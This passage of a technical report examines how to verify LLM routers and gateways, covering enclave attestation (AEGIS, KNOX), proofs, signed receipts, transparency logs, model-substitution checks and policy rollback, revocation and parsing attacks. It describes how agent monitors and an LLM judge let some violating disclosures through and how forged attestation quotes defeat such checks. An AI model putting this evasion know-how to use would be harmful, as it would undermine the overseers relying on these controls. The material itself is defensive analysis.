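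Even a perfect score on ten flaws is compatible with a true detection rate of about 70%. The planted flaws also broke rules that the researchers had already defined, whereas a malicious operator would try to hide a flaw that no reviewer had thought to look for. The 851 lines exclude the enclave toolkit, the base image and the build tools. Other projects use these too, so other people may examine them, but a flaw in them could equally expose the prompt.

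AEGIS shows that the router carried a request unaltered, but not that it enforced a usage policy. A router using AEGIS can't mask bank details, translate a request into another provider's format or remove a forbidden tool call, because each of these changes the bytes it carries. AEGIS also assumes the provider and the model are trustworthy, so it would deliver a malicious tool call from either intact.

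To prove that it enforced the claims manifest, the router would have to run much of the checking procedure inside the enclave. Authentication would have to move first, because the AEGIS host identifies the caller and could present anyone as the claims assistant. The enclave would also have to keep the nonce store and the budget counter between requests. An operator could then reset the budget by restoring an older saved copy. AEGIS avoids this problem by storing nothing between requests. Masking would add a filter, perhaps a model, that needs its own review.

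All of this adds to the code that a customer has to trust. Xie and colleagues applied a broader count to both systems and got 1,236 lines for AEGIS and 10,434 for the closest open-source enclave gateway. The larger system also selects providers, handles payments and transforms requests. When a gateway transforms requests, its quote shows that the transforming code ran, but the customer has to study that code to learn what reached the provider.

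A router could add a more limited check with less overhead. The enclave could compare the model, tools and token limit with the manifest, then either forward the request byte for byte or refuse it. It would also have to reject requests with repeated fields, and it could not enforce rules that require masking.

### KNOX and attested decisions

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) puts the policy check itself inside protected hardware. It was designed for regulatory sandboxes, where regulators can observe an AI system in a controlled environment before its release. The EU AI Act requires member states to establish at least one. A developer may want to prove how a model behaved in a sandbox without handing over the model's weights, the numbers that training produced.

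KNOX runs an AI agent and a monitor in a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX, which isolates the whole machine from its host. The models run on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor, which has its own protections. Before the agent reads any outside data, a planner model turns the user's prompt into what the paper calls an attested policy manifest. This manifest applies to a single prompt, unlike the insurer's, and lists the expected tool calls in order, the permitted system calls (requests to the operating system), the applicable regulations and the conditions for stopping.

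KNOX signs a digest of the inputs and the result together,

$$\mathrm{Sign}\big(H(p, C, R, \mathcal{T}, \Gamma)\big),$$

where $p$ is the prompt, $C$ the catalogue of tools and the system calls they need, $R$ the regulations, $\mathcal{T}$ the expected tool calls and $\Gamma$ the rules. A regulator can therefore confirm that the planner derived this policy from this prompt and that nobody substituted a looser one.

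The monitor compares each proposed call $\alpha$ with the expected call $e_j$ and lets it run only if $H(\alpha) = H(e_j)$ and the other rules hold. It signs a digest of the proposed call, the expected call, the rules and the verdict. It also links the records in a chain,

$$c_i = H(c_{i-1} \,\|\, seq_i \,\|\, m_i),$$

where $m_i$ is the digest of record $i$ and $seq_i$ its position. Removing or reordering a record changes the final value, which one hardware quote covers. The quote also certifies a signing key created inside the protected machine. Each signature with that key takes about 0.1 milliseconds, compared with about 4 for a hardware quote.

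Because KNOX produces a file, a regulator can check the evidence later and pass it to colleagues in another country. AEGIS assures only the client on the live connection. But even a complete KNOX file covers only the run that produced it, so it would not show whether the developer also ran the agent on an unprotected machine.

In tests with simulated tools and placeholder responses, the exact comparisons blocked every deviation and allowed every expected action. The method suits calls whose arguments are known in advance. It would not work for a letter that the agent writes during the run, because the digest of its text could not be computed beforehand.

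The data protection rules rely on a model as a judge, which was less reliable. When the agent was Gemma-3-12B, the judge blocked only 81.8% of the disclosures that broke the rules. The rest went through, even though a regulator could have verified that the check ran each time. With the other two agents, the judge blocked every such disclosure. It also blocked 4% to 10% of compliant disclosures, depending on the agent.

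The evidence also has a gap, because the hardware quote covers the machine's state at launch but not the system-call filters that KNOX installs for each prompt. The policy's digest identifies the filters that KNOX should have installed, but Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that the quote alone can't confirm that it installed them. Elsewhere they write that verifiers can confirm that the kernel enforced the network restrictions, but this is true only if the verifiers also trust KNOX's code to have installed the filters. They propose adding the installed filters to the machine's run-time measurements, which would close the gap.

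The added work took less than 1% of running time in every test. That figure excludes the overhead of running the models in protected hardware, which the paper puts below 7% based on earlier benchmarks.

### Proofs that need no enclave

A cryptographic proof can show that an action satisfies a policy without trusted hardware. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that an agent attach such a proof to each consequential action and that the receiving system reject actions without one.

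The method translates each logical rule into a polynomial that is zero when the rule holds and positive when it fails. The statement $t = t'$ becomes $(t - t')^2$. "And" becomes addition, because a sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are zero. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is zero if any factor is.

Part of the claims manifest shows how this works. Number the insurer's models 1 and 2, let $x$ be the number of the requested model, and let $t$ be the token limit. The rule "model 1 or model 2, and at most 2,000 tokens" becomes

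$$(x-1)^2 (x-2)^2 + r(t), \qquad r(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & t \le 2000 \\ 1 & t > 2000. \end{cases}$$

A request for model 2 with a limit of 1,500 gives 0 and passes. A request for model 3 with the same limit gives 4 and fails.

For this request, the proof would be pointless, because anyone who can read the request can check the rule directly. Proofs become useful when some of the data is private or the calculation is long. A succinct proof is short and quick to check, and a zero-knowledge proof also hides the private data. In Gabbay's scheme, a proof establishes

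$$\exists w.\; R_{\phi,\text{action}}(\text{pub}, w) = 0,$$

where $\phi$ is the policy, $\text{pub}$ the public data, $w$ the private data and $R$ the polynomial form of the rule. The insurer could use such a proof to show an auditor that its calls stayed within the daily budget without revealing how many tokens each one used.

However, the proof shows only that suitable private data exist. An operator could invent token counts that fit the budget and prove a true statement about them. To prevent this, the public data would have to tie the counts to real calls, for example by including a digest of usage records signed by the provider.

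| | Hardware attestation | Cryptographic proof |
|---|---|---|
| What the verifier must trust | The hardware's maker, the machine's physical security and the review of the program | The proof system's assumptions and parameters, and the compiler that translates the policy |
| What it can show | A known program handled the request | The supplied data satisfy a formal rule |
| Rules it can cover | Any check a program can run, including a guardrail | Rules expressible in formal logic, including recursive calculations |
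| Present cost | About 6 ms per small request in AEGIS, and under 1% of running time in KNOX | No published measurements for Gabbay's scheme |

Neither method shows that the policy was a good one, and neither does a signature. "Give no legal advice" would need a formal definition before anyone could prove compliance with it. A proof also can't show that an operator didn't copy a prompt, whereas an enclave can keep the operator from seeing it. The proof would therefore not replace the enclave for a customer worried about a router reading its traffic.

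Gabbay's paper presents the mathematics and a plan, but no working system. It leaves measuring the cost of proving, testing the compiler and auditing policies to future work. An insurer could deploy something like AEGIS today, but it can't yet judge whether it could afford to generate one of these proofs for every model call.

### When the operator can open the machine

*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that enclaves separate the party that runs the chip from the party that secures it and the party that controls the data. Recent attacks have weakened that separation, especially where the party running the chip can also open the server.

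In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device on the memory bus to observe encrypted data. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reports that it exposed a certification key on which Intel TDX attestation depends. In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues described a second attack in *DDRop* and used it to forge attestation reports on Intel TDX. It works because server memory encryption doesn't guarantee freshness, so a processor can accept old data as current. The attack requires software control of the server and brief physical access, and SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* puts the cost of the device at under $200. The effect on AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP, was more limited.

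The manufacturers don't promise that their products will stop such attacks. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research does not change its position that these physical attacks are out of scope. AMD announces no plans for mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), for the same reason. Both companies responded similarly to DDRop, which a simple software patch can't fix.

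Some attacks don't require physical access. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on SEV-SNP that lets a malicious hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, read protected memory or forge valid attestation reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another software-only attack, which extracts a root secret from an older generation of AMD server chips.

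A forged quote defeats the verification procedure. The client finds the right measurement, nonce and certificate under a valid signature, so it sends its prompt to an ordinary machine. If an attacker can forge quotes, $\mathrm{Adv}^{\text{quote}}$ in the AEGIS bound is no longer negligible, and the bound no longer guarantees confidentiality. The evidence from KNOX also fails, because a developer who can forge quotes can certify a run that never happened.

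Both designs leave physical attacks out of their threat models, which matters more when the operator can reach the hardware. A router operator who rents an AWS Nitro enclave normally has no access to Amazon's servers, so the customer relies on Amazon to keep the operator away from them. An operator who runs TDX on its own premises has physical access to the servers and is also the party under suspicion. Duddu and colleagues write that KNOX's security properties would apply once manufacturers defend against the memory attacks, but the manufacturers' statements give little reason to expect that soon.

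Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will end SGX, which isolates selected parts of an application, in favour of TDX, which isolates whole virtual machines. Existing programs are easier to move into TDX, but a customer then has to trust an operating system as well as the gateway. Intel plans better attestation for TDX but has given no date. Until then, a customer who receives a valid TDX quote from a router should also find out who owns the server and who can open it.

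## Signed records of what was asked and answered

Suppose a claimant complains in March about a letter that the claims assistant drafted in October. The connection the assistant verified has long since closed, so the insurer needs a record of the call. That record can support three conclusions: that the gateway made a particular decision under a particular policy, that a particular response belongs to a particular request, and that nobody has altered the history since. Each conclusion needs different evidence, and a record can establish one without establishing the others.

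### A receipt for one call

A receipt is a signed record that identifies a request, a decision or a response by its digest. For the claim summary at 09:00 on 7 October, the insurer's gateway could issue this one:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-10-07T09:00:02Z",
  "caller": "claims-assistant",
  "policy_digest": "b71...",
  "request_digest": "e52...",
  "decision": "allow",
  "response_digest": "4c0...",
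  "key_id": "gateway-2026",
  "signature": "(added after signing)"
}
```

The policy digest, the request digest and the decision support the first claim. An auditor who has the manifest and the original request can hash both, compare the results with the digests in the receipt, and apply the rules again. If the manifest forbids a request that the gateway allowed, the signed receipt is evidence of the gateway's mistake. The request and response digests together support the second claim. Nothing in the receipt supports the third, because the operator could delete the receipt or sign a different one later.

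The gateway signs each receipt with its own key, so the receipt shows only what the operator claims it did. *CATP* (2026), which describes receipts for agents' tool calls, acknowledges that a receipt can't prove that the host was honest or in what order it did things. But if the operator later gives a different account, a customer who kept the receipt can show that it contradicts the signed one.

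*CATP* copies the policy digest from the entry made when the gateway enforced the policy. A gateway that instead built its receipts in the evening from the file on disk could attribute the morning's calls to a policy that arrived at noon. In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), the policy engine stores a record of its decision before signing a receipt, so that a crash doesn't leave a receipt without a record. If the caller sends an identical request again, the engine returns the original decision and receipt without adding a second record. The insurer's gateway already opens its record before forwarding a call, so it can issue the receipt when it completes that record.

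Refused calls need receipts too, because those receipts are the best evidence that a control works. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* (2026) requires receipts for allowed, denied and deferred actions. Each receipt must include the reason, the policy that matched and the name of anyone who approved the action.

Digests keep claim files out of the audit record, but they are useless if the insurer has deleted the original text. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a signed format that stores the full messages, tool calls and reasoning traces. An insurer that adopted it would have to protect claimants' medical details in its audit records as carefully as in its claims database.

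### Tying a response to a request

Software between the application and the model often adds fields to a request, which makes its digest harder to compute. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a protocol for this problem that adds an `attestation` field to ordinary JSON requests and responses and leaves the rest unchanged. Despite the field's name, the protocol doesn't need an enclave. An issuer, which may be the provider or a trusted gateway, signs a statement that links the request to the response.

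The client first chooses a binding mode $B$, which determines the part $R_B$ of the request that the digest covers. The request commitment is

$$c = \mathrm{SHA256}\big(\text{tag} \,\|\, \mathrm{JCS}(B, R_B, N)\big),$$

where $N$ is an optional nonce and the tag is a fixed label that stops anyone from passing off one kind of digest as another. The client computes $c$ from the request it sent, and the issuer computes it from the request it received. If the two differ, the client reports a request mismatch. There are three modes:

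- `full` covers the whole request, apart from the `attestation` field.
- `top_level_exclude` covers everything except the fields that the client names, such as a tracking number that a load balancer adds.
- `top_level_include` covers only the fields that the client names.

The third mode also lists which of the named fields were absent. Suppose the assistant names `model`, `messages` and `tools` but declares no tools. The commitment then records that `tools` was absent, so a router that adds the field to offer the model `send_email` causes a mismatch. The router could still raise the token limit undetected, because the assistant didn't name that field. For the insurer, `top_level_exclude` is the safer choice because forgetting to name a field causes a false alarm, whereas in the third mode it lets changes to that field go undetected.

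Guan recommends the nonce partly for privacy. Without it, anyone who sees the commitment to a short request can hash likely questions until one matches. But the issuer returns the nonce in the same signed field as the commitment, so anyone who has the whole field can include the nonce in each guess. The nonce therefore protects only against lists of digests computed in advance, and an insurer that shares receipts should leave the nonce out of them.

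### Three chunks, one deleted

For a complete response, the issuer hashes the whole JSON object and signs the digest together with $c$. A streamed response arrives in chunks, and signing each chunk separately wouldn't reveal a deletion, because the signatures on the remaining chunks would still be valid. For example, if an answer arrives as "The claim is", " not" and " covered.", deleting the second chunk reverses its meaning.

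AEX hashes each chunk $C_i$ together with its position and links the results:

$$H_i = \mathrm{SHA256}\big(\text{tag} \,\|\, i \,\|\, \mathrm{JCS}(C_i)\big), \qquad k_i = \mathrm{SHA256}(k_{i-1} \,\|\, H_i).$$

The starting value $k_0$ is a digest of the request commitment $c$ and of $e$, the commitment to the request that the model actually received. The two are equal if nobody changed the request on the way. The issuer signs the final value $k_3$ and the chunk count, and attaches the signature to the last chunk. If an attacker deletes " not", the two sides compute different values:

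| Step | Issuer | Client |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $k_1$ from "The claim is" | $k_1$ from "The claim is" |
| 2 | $k_2$ from " not" in position 2 | $k_2'$ from " covered." in position 2 |
| 3 | $k_3$ from " covered." in position 3 | No third chunk |
| Result | Signs $k_3$ and a count of 3 | Has $k_2'$ and a count of 2 |

The client finds that $k_2' \neq k_3$ and rejects the answer as tampered. An attacker who deletes the last chunk also deletes the signature, so the client reports a truncated stream. Moving the signature to the second chunk fails because $k_2 \neq k_3$. The attacker also can't substitute a complete signed answer to a different question, because the chain starts from the request.

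The client detects the deletion only when the stream ends, and by then a claims handler may have read "The claim is covered." The issuer can allow earlier checks by signing checkpoints during the stream, each covering the chunks sent so far. An agent should not run a streamed tool call until a signature covers it.

### When the gateway changes the message

The chain detects every change to a message, but a gateway has to make some changes to enforce its policy. The insurer's gateway masks bank details in the request and might restore them in the answer, as PayPal's does. A provider's signature would then cover the masked request and the answer before restoration, and the assistant has neither. Without more information, the assistant can't distinguish this gateway from a malicious router.

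AEX handles this with signed transform receipts. For a request, the gateway signs the commitments from before and after the change, along with a label for the policy it applied. If several intermediaries change the request, their receipts must form an unbroken chain from $c$ to $e$, all using the client's binding mode and nonce. If the mode could vary, an intermediary could switch to a looser one that hid its change. For a response, the provider signs its original output, and each intermediary signs a receipt linking the version it received to the one it passed on.

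These receipts show who changed a message, but the assistant can't tell from them what changed. A gateway could label a change "mask bank details" and also delete the word "not". Guan acknowledges that AEX doesn't prove that a transform is correct or minimal. An auditor who obtains both versions can hash and compare them, but the assistant has to trust the gateway. The more freedom a gateway has to rewrite answers, the less the provider's signature on the original is worth to the application.

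If anyone rewrites the output, it also can't be checked early. Checkpoints cover the provider's original stream, which the assistant doesn't receive in that case, so AEX forbids them.

The receipts can let the provider recover what the gateway masked. To sign its output, the provider needs the masked request, the commitment to the original and the nonce. If the gateway masked only an eight-digit account number, the provider could try all 100 million possibilities until one matched the commitment, which would take an ordinary computer minutes. A secret random value in the original request would prevent this if the gateway removed it along with the account number.

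Guan's prototype passed all 60 of its automated tests, and all 100 measured runs ended with a verified response. Verification took a median of 0.5 milliseconds for a simple response and 1.5 milliseconds for a transformed stream. The tests show that the protocol can be built, but they ran on one machine with a simulated provider, so they don't show that it would work across real providers.

### A log that outsiders can check

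For the third claim, the insurer needs to show that its collection of receipts is the same one it had in October. Linking the receipts in a hash chain, as KNOX does, only partly solves this, because a chain with its latest entries cut off is still valid. *PerceptFence* (2026), a design for assistants that can see a user's screen, notes that its own chain check accepts a list shortened this way, or an empty one.

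A transparency log arranges its records in a Merkle tree, in which each node is the hash of the two nodes below it. If $h_1$ to $h_4$ are the digests of four receipts, the top of the tree, called the root, is

$$R_4 = H\big(H(h_1, h_2),\; H(h_3, h_4)\big).$$

The operator signs the root and the number of records to produce a checkpoint. To prove that the third receipt is in the log, the operator supplies $h_4$ and $H(h_1, h_2)$ as an inclusion proof, and the auditor recomputes $R_4$. For a log of a million receipts, the proof needs only about 20 digests, or 640 bytes.

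A consistency proof shows that a newer log extends an older one. After two more receipts, the root is

$$R_6 = H\big(R_4,\; H(h_5, h_6)\big).$$

Anyone who kept $R_4$ needs only $H(h_5, h_6)$ to check the new root. If the operator has altered the second receipt since then, it cannot feasibly find a value that passes the check.

Only someone who kept the old root can run this check. The operator could also maintain two histories and show one to customers and the other to auditors. A talk at FOSDEM (2025), an open-source software conference, gives this as the reason for witnesses. A witness keeps the last checkpoint it accepted and signs a new one only after verifying that the new checkpoint extends the old one. If auditors require signatures from two of three witnesses, an operator with two histories needs at least one witness to sign both.

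Adding a log need not take much code. Filippo Valsorda added one to a small server for public keys with a change of about 250 lines.

The gateway vendor Traefik Labs announced a product of this kind, the Sovereign Trust Plane, on 15 September 2026. According to the company, the product commits digests of the gateway's logs to a transparency log, while the logs themselves stay in the customer's storage. It records every approval and refusal with the policy behind it, whereas ordinary monitoring often records only a sample. Witnesses receive checkpoints and proofs but no requests. A customer can use a public witness that Traefik runs, or set up its own under an auditor's control. A witness controlled by the gateway team would add little, because the team could have it sign a rewritten history.

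Traefik Labs' *What's new in Traefik Hub?* (2026) lists the transparency log as generally available from 30 September. A release two weeks later set the minimum interval between checkpoints at 100 milliseconds for local files and 1 to 1.2 seconds for Amazon's and Google's storage. Witnesses protect an entry only once they have signed a checkpoint that covers it, so an operator can still remove the entry unnoticed within that interval.

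Verifying a log also doesn't show whether the recorded calls followed the policy. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that people often check that the operator runs the log correctly but forget to look for signs of wrongdoing in the entries. The insurer's log could pass every cryptographic check and still contain a hundred receipts for calls that broke the policy.

### Calls that nobody logged

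If the gateway forwards a request without writing a receipt, the log contains nothing that could fail a check. A consistency proof shows that nobody removed an entry, but not that the operator logged every call. Numbering the receipts doesn't solve this, because the gateway numbers only the calls it records.

Records can be incomplete by accident. Traefik's release notes for November 2026 describe a fix for its gateway, which had not counted token usage for certain streams that ended with an incomplete or failed response. A transparency log would have preserved the incomplete records in the same way as complete ones.

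One remedy is for the assistant to reject any answer that arrives without a receipt and an inclusion proof, so the operator can't skip the log unless the caller cooperates. Another is to compare the log with a record that someone else keeps. A draft submitted to the IETF requires evidence about AI agents to make both omissions and tampering detectable.

*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) applies this comparison to billing. The user signs an authorisation for each request, and an auditor matches the authorisations against the calls that the provider accepted, including those that later failed. If required evidence is missing at the deadline, the audit counts as incomplete. If the claims assistant sent 1,000 requests in a day and the provider billed for all of them, but the gateway's log contains only 990, then ten calls went through without a receipt. A bill for 1,004 calls, four more than the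 assistant sent, would suggest that someone else was using the account. Neither comparison would reveal calls made through an employee's personal account.

### Which model answered

A router can sign and log the name "GPT-5" while running a cheaper model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) investigated this in "shadow APIs", third-party services that sell access to proprietary models through undocumented routes, typically in regions where the official provider doesn't offer it. Starting from the code published with papers at two 2024 conferences, they found 17 of these services, used in 187 academic papers.

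Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on each of three popular services out of the 17. Of these 24 endpoints, 11 (45.83%) failed a fingerprint check. The researchers don't extend this percentage to the other 14 services.

The check used LLMmap, a tool that sends chosen questions and compares the answers with profiles of known models. At two services, the endpoint sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. But in 4 of the 11 failures, the closest match was larger or newer than the model on sale, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A service would be unlikely to save money with such a substitution, so some failures may come from careless routing or from LLMmap failing to distinguish related models.

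The researchers measured the error rate on six endpoints they built with known models. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. At a 3% rate of false flags, 24 honest endpoints would produce less than one false failure on average, so errors of this size can't explain 11 failures. A second method, Model Equality Testing, checks whether an endpoint's answers come from the same statistical distribution as the official ones. It wrongly flagged 4.67% of honest cases and missed 18.67% of substitutions.

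Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one. Gemini-2.5-flash passed the fingerprint check at all three services, yet its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 83.82% on the official service to about 37%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the right model but reduced how much it could reason. A service can also switch models after the test, or recognise the published test questions and send only those to the real model.

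A provider's signature would address router fraud more directly. If the provider used AEX to sign each response along with the model's name, a router couldn't pass off GLM-4's text as GPT-5's. AEX could also expose a router that lowered the reasoning setting, if the request commitment covers that field. It wouldn't expose a provider that substituted models itself, because AEX doesn't prove which model weights produced an answer.

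| | Signed provider statement | LLMmap | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question it answers | Did the provider send this response to this request? | Which known model do the answers resemble? | Do the answers follow the official distribution? |
| What it covers | Each signed response | The endpoint during the test | The tested questions during the test |
| What it needs | A provider willing to sign | Profiles of known models | Samples from the official service |
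| Honest cases wrongly flagged | None if the software works and nobody alters the messages | 3% | 4.67% |
| Substitutions missed | All of those by the provider | 5% | 18.67% |

Customers can already run the statistical tests on their own, but signed responses depend on the providers. Zhang and colleagues ask providers to offer simple verification endpoints, and Guan presents AEX as a way to do so. Customers could still run the tests on signed responses. If the answers no longer resembled the named model's, the provider couldn't blame a router for the difference.

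## When the signature is valid and the wrong rules are applied

Signed records can show which policy the gateway applied to a call, but the insurer may have withdrawn that policy weeks earlier. The gateway can apply the wrong rules even when the signature is valid. It may load an old file, interpret the right file differently than its author intended, or apply rules that were already wrong when the security team signed them.

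### Old rules with good signatures

Suppose version 6 of the claims manifest also permitted a tool called `issue_refund`, and the security team removed that tool in version 7. The team set version 6 to expire on 31 October so that a gateway slow to update wouldn't stop working on 1 October. Throughout October, both versions have valid signatures and neither has expired. If someone with access to the policy store puts version 6 back, a gateway that checks only signatures and dates will permit refunds again. This is a rollback attack, though an administrator restoring a backup could do the same by accident. In a freeze attack, the intruder keeps serving version 7 after the team has published version 8.

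The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for distributing software updates securely, addresses both attacks, and its methods also work for policies. Every signed file has a version number, which lets the client reject version 6, and an expiry date, which limits how long a freeze can last.

For a tight limit, something has to expire every few hours, but the security team can't fetch an offline key that often. TUF therefore divides signing among four roles. At the insurer, they could work like this:

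- **Root:** Several managers keep keys offline and sign the list of keys that the other roles may use. Each gateway starts with a trusted copy of this list.
- **Targets:** The security team signs a list of manifests and their digests.
- **Snapshot:** This role signs the current version numbers of all such lists, so an intruder can't combine a new claims policy with an outdated company-wide one.
- **Timestamp:** A server automatically signs a short-lived statement containing the digest of the latest snapshot.

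A gateway checking for updates verifies the root file first, then the timestamp, the snapshot and the targets. If timestamp statements expire after an hour, an intruder can hide version 8 for about an hour before the gateway detects a problem. The timestamp key is the easiest to steal because it is kept on an online server, but a thief with only that key can't write new rules.

Version counters have drawbacks. A newly installed gateway has no stored version, so it would accept version 6 unless its configuration sets a minimum. If version 7 is faulty, the team can't redeploy version 6 and has to sign the old rules again as version 8. The Update Framework's *Security* page describes a fast-forward attack, in which an intruder publishes a file with a very large version number and clients then reject every genuine update as too old. To recover, the root managers replace the timestamp and snapshot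 keys, and clients delete the version records that depended on them.

Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls regular re-signing by far the most controversial part of TUF, because it addresses a fairly narrow threat. Re-signing also adds a point of failure, since a crashed timestamp server eventually leaves every gateway without a current statement. For usage policies, though, an expired statement reveals not only a freeze attack but also a broken download job, which likewise leaves a gateway on old rules.

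Rollback checks can be faulty. *CVE-2022-29173 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in go-tuf, a Go implementation of TUF. The rollback checks in go-tuf were wrong for every role except root, so an attacker could make clients install older software. The insurer can easily test for this by offering each gateway a genuine copy of version 6.

### 15,000 calls under withdrawn rules

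Even without an attacker, a gateway keeps applying a withdrawn policy until it fetches the new one. If it caches a policy for $T$ seconds and handles $r$ requests per second, up to $rT$ calls go through under the old rules. At 50 requests per second and a 300-second cache, that is

$$50 \times 300 = 15{,}000$$

calls, or 7,500 on average if the withdrawal comes at a random point in the cycle. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, argues that access systems inherited such delays from a time when people made the requests. At one request per second, a 60-second delay lets 60 unauthorised operations through, but an agent making 100 per second gets 6,000.

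The obvious remedy is to check more often. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) measured how long a broker kept accepting requests after a revocation. With a 5-second polling interval and a 5-second cache, the delay averaged 2.6 seconds and was at most 5.2 seconds.

Parakhin proposes limiting the number of operations instead of the time. A credential works for $n$ operations, after which the agent has to obtain a new one, so a faster agent simply reaches the limit sooner. For the insurer's gateway, the options compare as follows:

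| Method | Calls under withdrawn rules | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Cache for 300 seconds | Up to 15,000 | Long exposure |
| Poll every 5 seconds | About 260 | 60 times as many lookups |
| Push changes, arriving within 1 second | About 50 | A lost message leaves the old rules in force |
| Recheck after every 100 calls | Up to 100 | Lookups increase with traffic |
| Check before every call | Only calls already past the check | Every call waits for the policy service |

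In Parakhin's simulation of an agent making 100 operations per time step, a 60-step cache let through 6,000 unauthorised operations, pushed revocation let through 500, and a 50-operation limit let through 50. These figures follow from the formulas and the assumed delays, so the simulation checks the arithmetic but does not test a working system. A quiet gateway that handles one call per minute would take 100 minutes to reach a limit of 100 operations, so the insurer would also need a time limit. The operation limit applies to each credential separately, so twenty gateways, each with its own credential, could make 2,000 calls between them.

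Revocation at a large provider can take much longer than any of these designs assume. *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (Leon, 2026) reports ten trials by the security company Aikido. Deleted keys with access to Gemini kept working for 8 to 23 minutes (median about 16), although Google stated in its interface that the keys could no longer make requests. One minute after deletion, Google accepted 79% of requests in one trial and 5% in another. Other Google credentials stopped working within about 5 seconds or 1 minute, so the company's scale doesn't explain the delay. Google first declined to fix the problem but reopened the report in May 2026.

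An insurer whose Google key leaks can change its manifest immediately, but that doesn't stop a thief who uses the key without going through the gateway. Leon recommends assuming that a deleted key works for another 30 minutes. Leon also cites an earlier finding that deleted AWS keys worked for another four seconds, long enough to create new credentials. Counting the thief's calls therefore understates the damage when one of them can create lasting access.

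The application may also hold an old copy of the rules. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) tested multi-agent systems after their permissions changed. Agents working from a cached policy broke the current one in 120 of 240 evaluations, compared with 1 of 240 when they reread it first. Checking the version of an outdated proposal didn't produce a permitted alternative in any of 120 cases, while rereading the policy produced one every time. If version 8 replaced email with post, the claims assistant might keep proposing emails that the gateway refuses, and claimants would receive nothing. The insurer has to update the assistant's instructions along with the manifest.

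### EHV and synchronised policies

In *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, Sharma (2026) proposes a system for distributing signed policy updates to many agents in hospitals and other regulated settings. EHV orders the updates with vector clocks, which keep one counter for each source of updates. An update replaces another only if none of its counters is lower and at least one is higher. Because this order doesn't depend on the system clock, an attacker can't make an old policy look new by changing the time.

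Two departments can still publish conflicting updates. If the insurer's security team issues one with counters (8, 3) and its lawyers issue one with (7, 4), neither replaces the other. Sharma's merge rule covers only updates where one comes later than the other, and the formal check of the design excludes realistic conflicts. The insurer could apply the stricter of the two, as Rajagopalan and Rao do when combining policies.

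The enforcement code runs in protected hardware, which confirms the policy's digest once per 60-second epoch. An update that just misses a check waits up to 59 seconds for the next one. Sharma calculates that agents making 500,000 recommendations an hour would carry out up to 8,194 actions under the old rules in that time. At the insurer's 50 requests per second, up to 2,950 would go through. A signed emergency reset is meant to cut the wait to under a second, but an attacker who can block the signal can prevent this.

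Sharma compares the 8,194 actions with 168 million under a 14-day manual process and calls this a reduction of five orders of magnitude. The ratio is about 20,500, which is closer to four orders of magnitude. The 14 days also include protocol review, committee approval and staff retraining, which faster distribution doesn't shorten. The claimed enforcement time of under a millisecond is a design target with no measurements to support it. The formal check found no violations, but it covered only 324 distinct states and a single agent.

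EHV enforces rules by blocking forbidden tokens while the model generates its answer, so the organisation has to control how the model runs. The insurer uses hosted models, so it could adopt only EHV's method of distributing updates.

### When someone else can use the key

A thief who can use the security team's private key can sign a version 8 that restores `issue_refund`. Version counters and expiry dates don't help, because the thief chooses them. In a close parallel, LiteLLM's own pipeline signed the project's malicious October release.

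A hardware security module signs whatever the connected computer submits, so it can't prevent misuse of the key. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* lists threshold signing among the further protections needed against insiders and key extraction (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026).

With threshold signing, a policy is valid only if at least $t$ of $n$ keyholders approve it. Suppose a thief has a probability $p$ of 5% of obtaining any one key. If the thefts are independent, the probability of obtaining at least two of three keys is

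$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx 0.7\%.$$

The arrangement can also make signing more reliable. If each keyholder is unreachable 10% of the time, signing is blocked 2.8% of the time under a two-of-three rule, 10% with a single keyholder, and 27% if all three must sign. However, thefts are often not independent, as with the two stolen LiteLLM tokens. Open Policy Agent also allows only one signature per bundle, so the insurer would need a scheme in which several people's key shares produce one ordinary signature.

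After a key is stolen, the insurer has to replace it at every gateway. In The Update Framework, a new root file needs enough signatures from both the old keys and the new ones, and its version number must be exactly one higher than the previous file's. A gateway that has been off for a year can download each missed file in turn until it reaches the current keys. The insurer must also re-sign any current manifest that relied on the stolen key. An attacker who controls the distribution server can hide the new root file until the old one expires, so the old file's expiry date limits how long the stolen key remains useful. If a thief obtains enough root keys to sign a new root file, the insurer has to deliver replacements by another route.

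### One document, two readings

A verifier and a policy engine can interpret the same file differently. Suppose an intruder in the policy store adds a second token limit above the real one:

```
"max_output_tokens": 200000,
"max_output_tokens": 2000,
```

The canonical encoding forbids repeated names, but many parsers accept them, which can let an intruder change the enforced limit without a key. If the verifier's parser keeps the last value, the verifier rebuilds the manifest with 2,000 and the signature matches. If the gateway then passes the original file to a policy engine that keeps the first value, the engine enforces a limit of 200,000.

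JCS can lose digits from very large numbers, which causes the same problem. Suppose a manifest lists the claims that an assistant may open, including number 9007199254740992. JCS encodes 9007199254740993 the same way, so an intruder could substitute that number without invalidating the signature. An engine that reads whole numbers exactly would then permit the wrong claim.

The gateway can prevent both attacks by rejecting repeated names and giving the policy engine the canonical bytes it verified, never the original file. However, it will then also refuse some harmless but carelessly written files.

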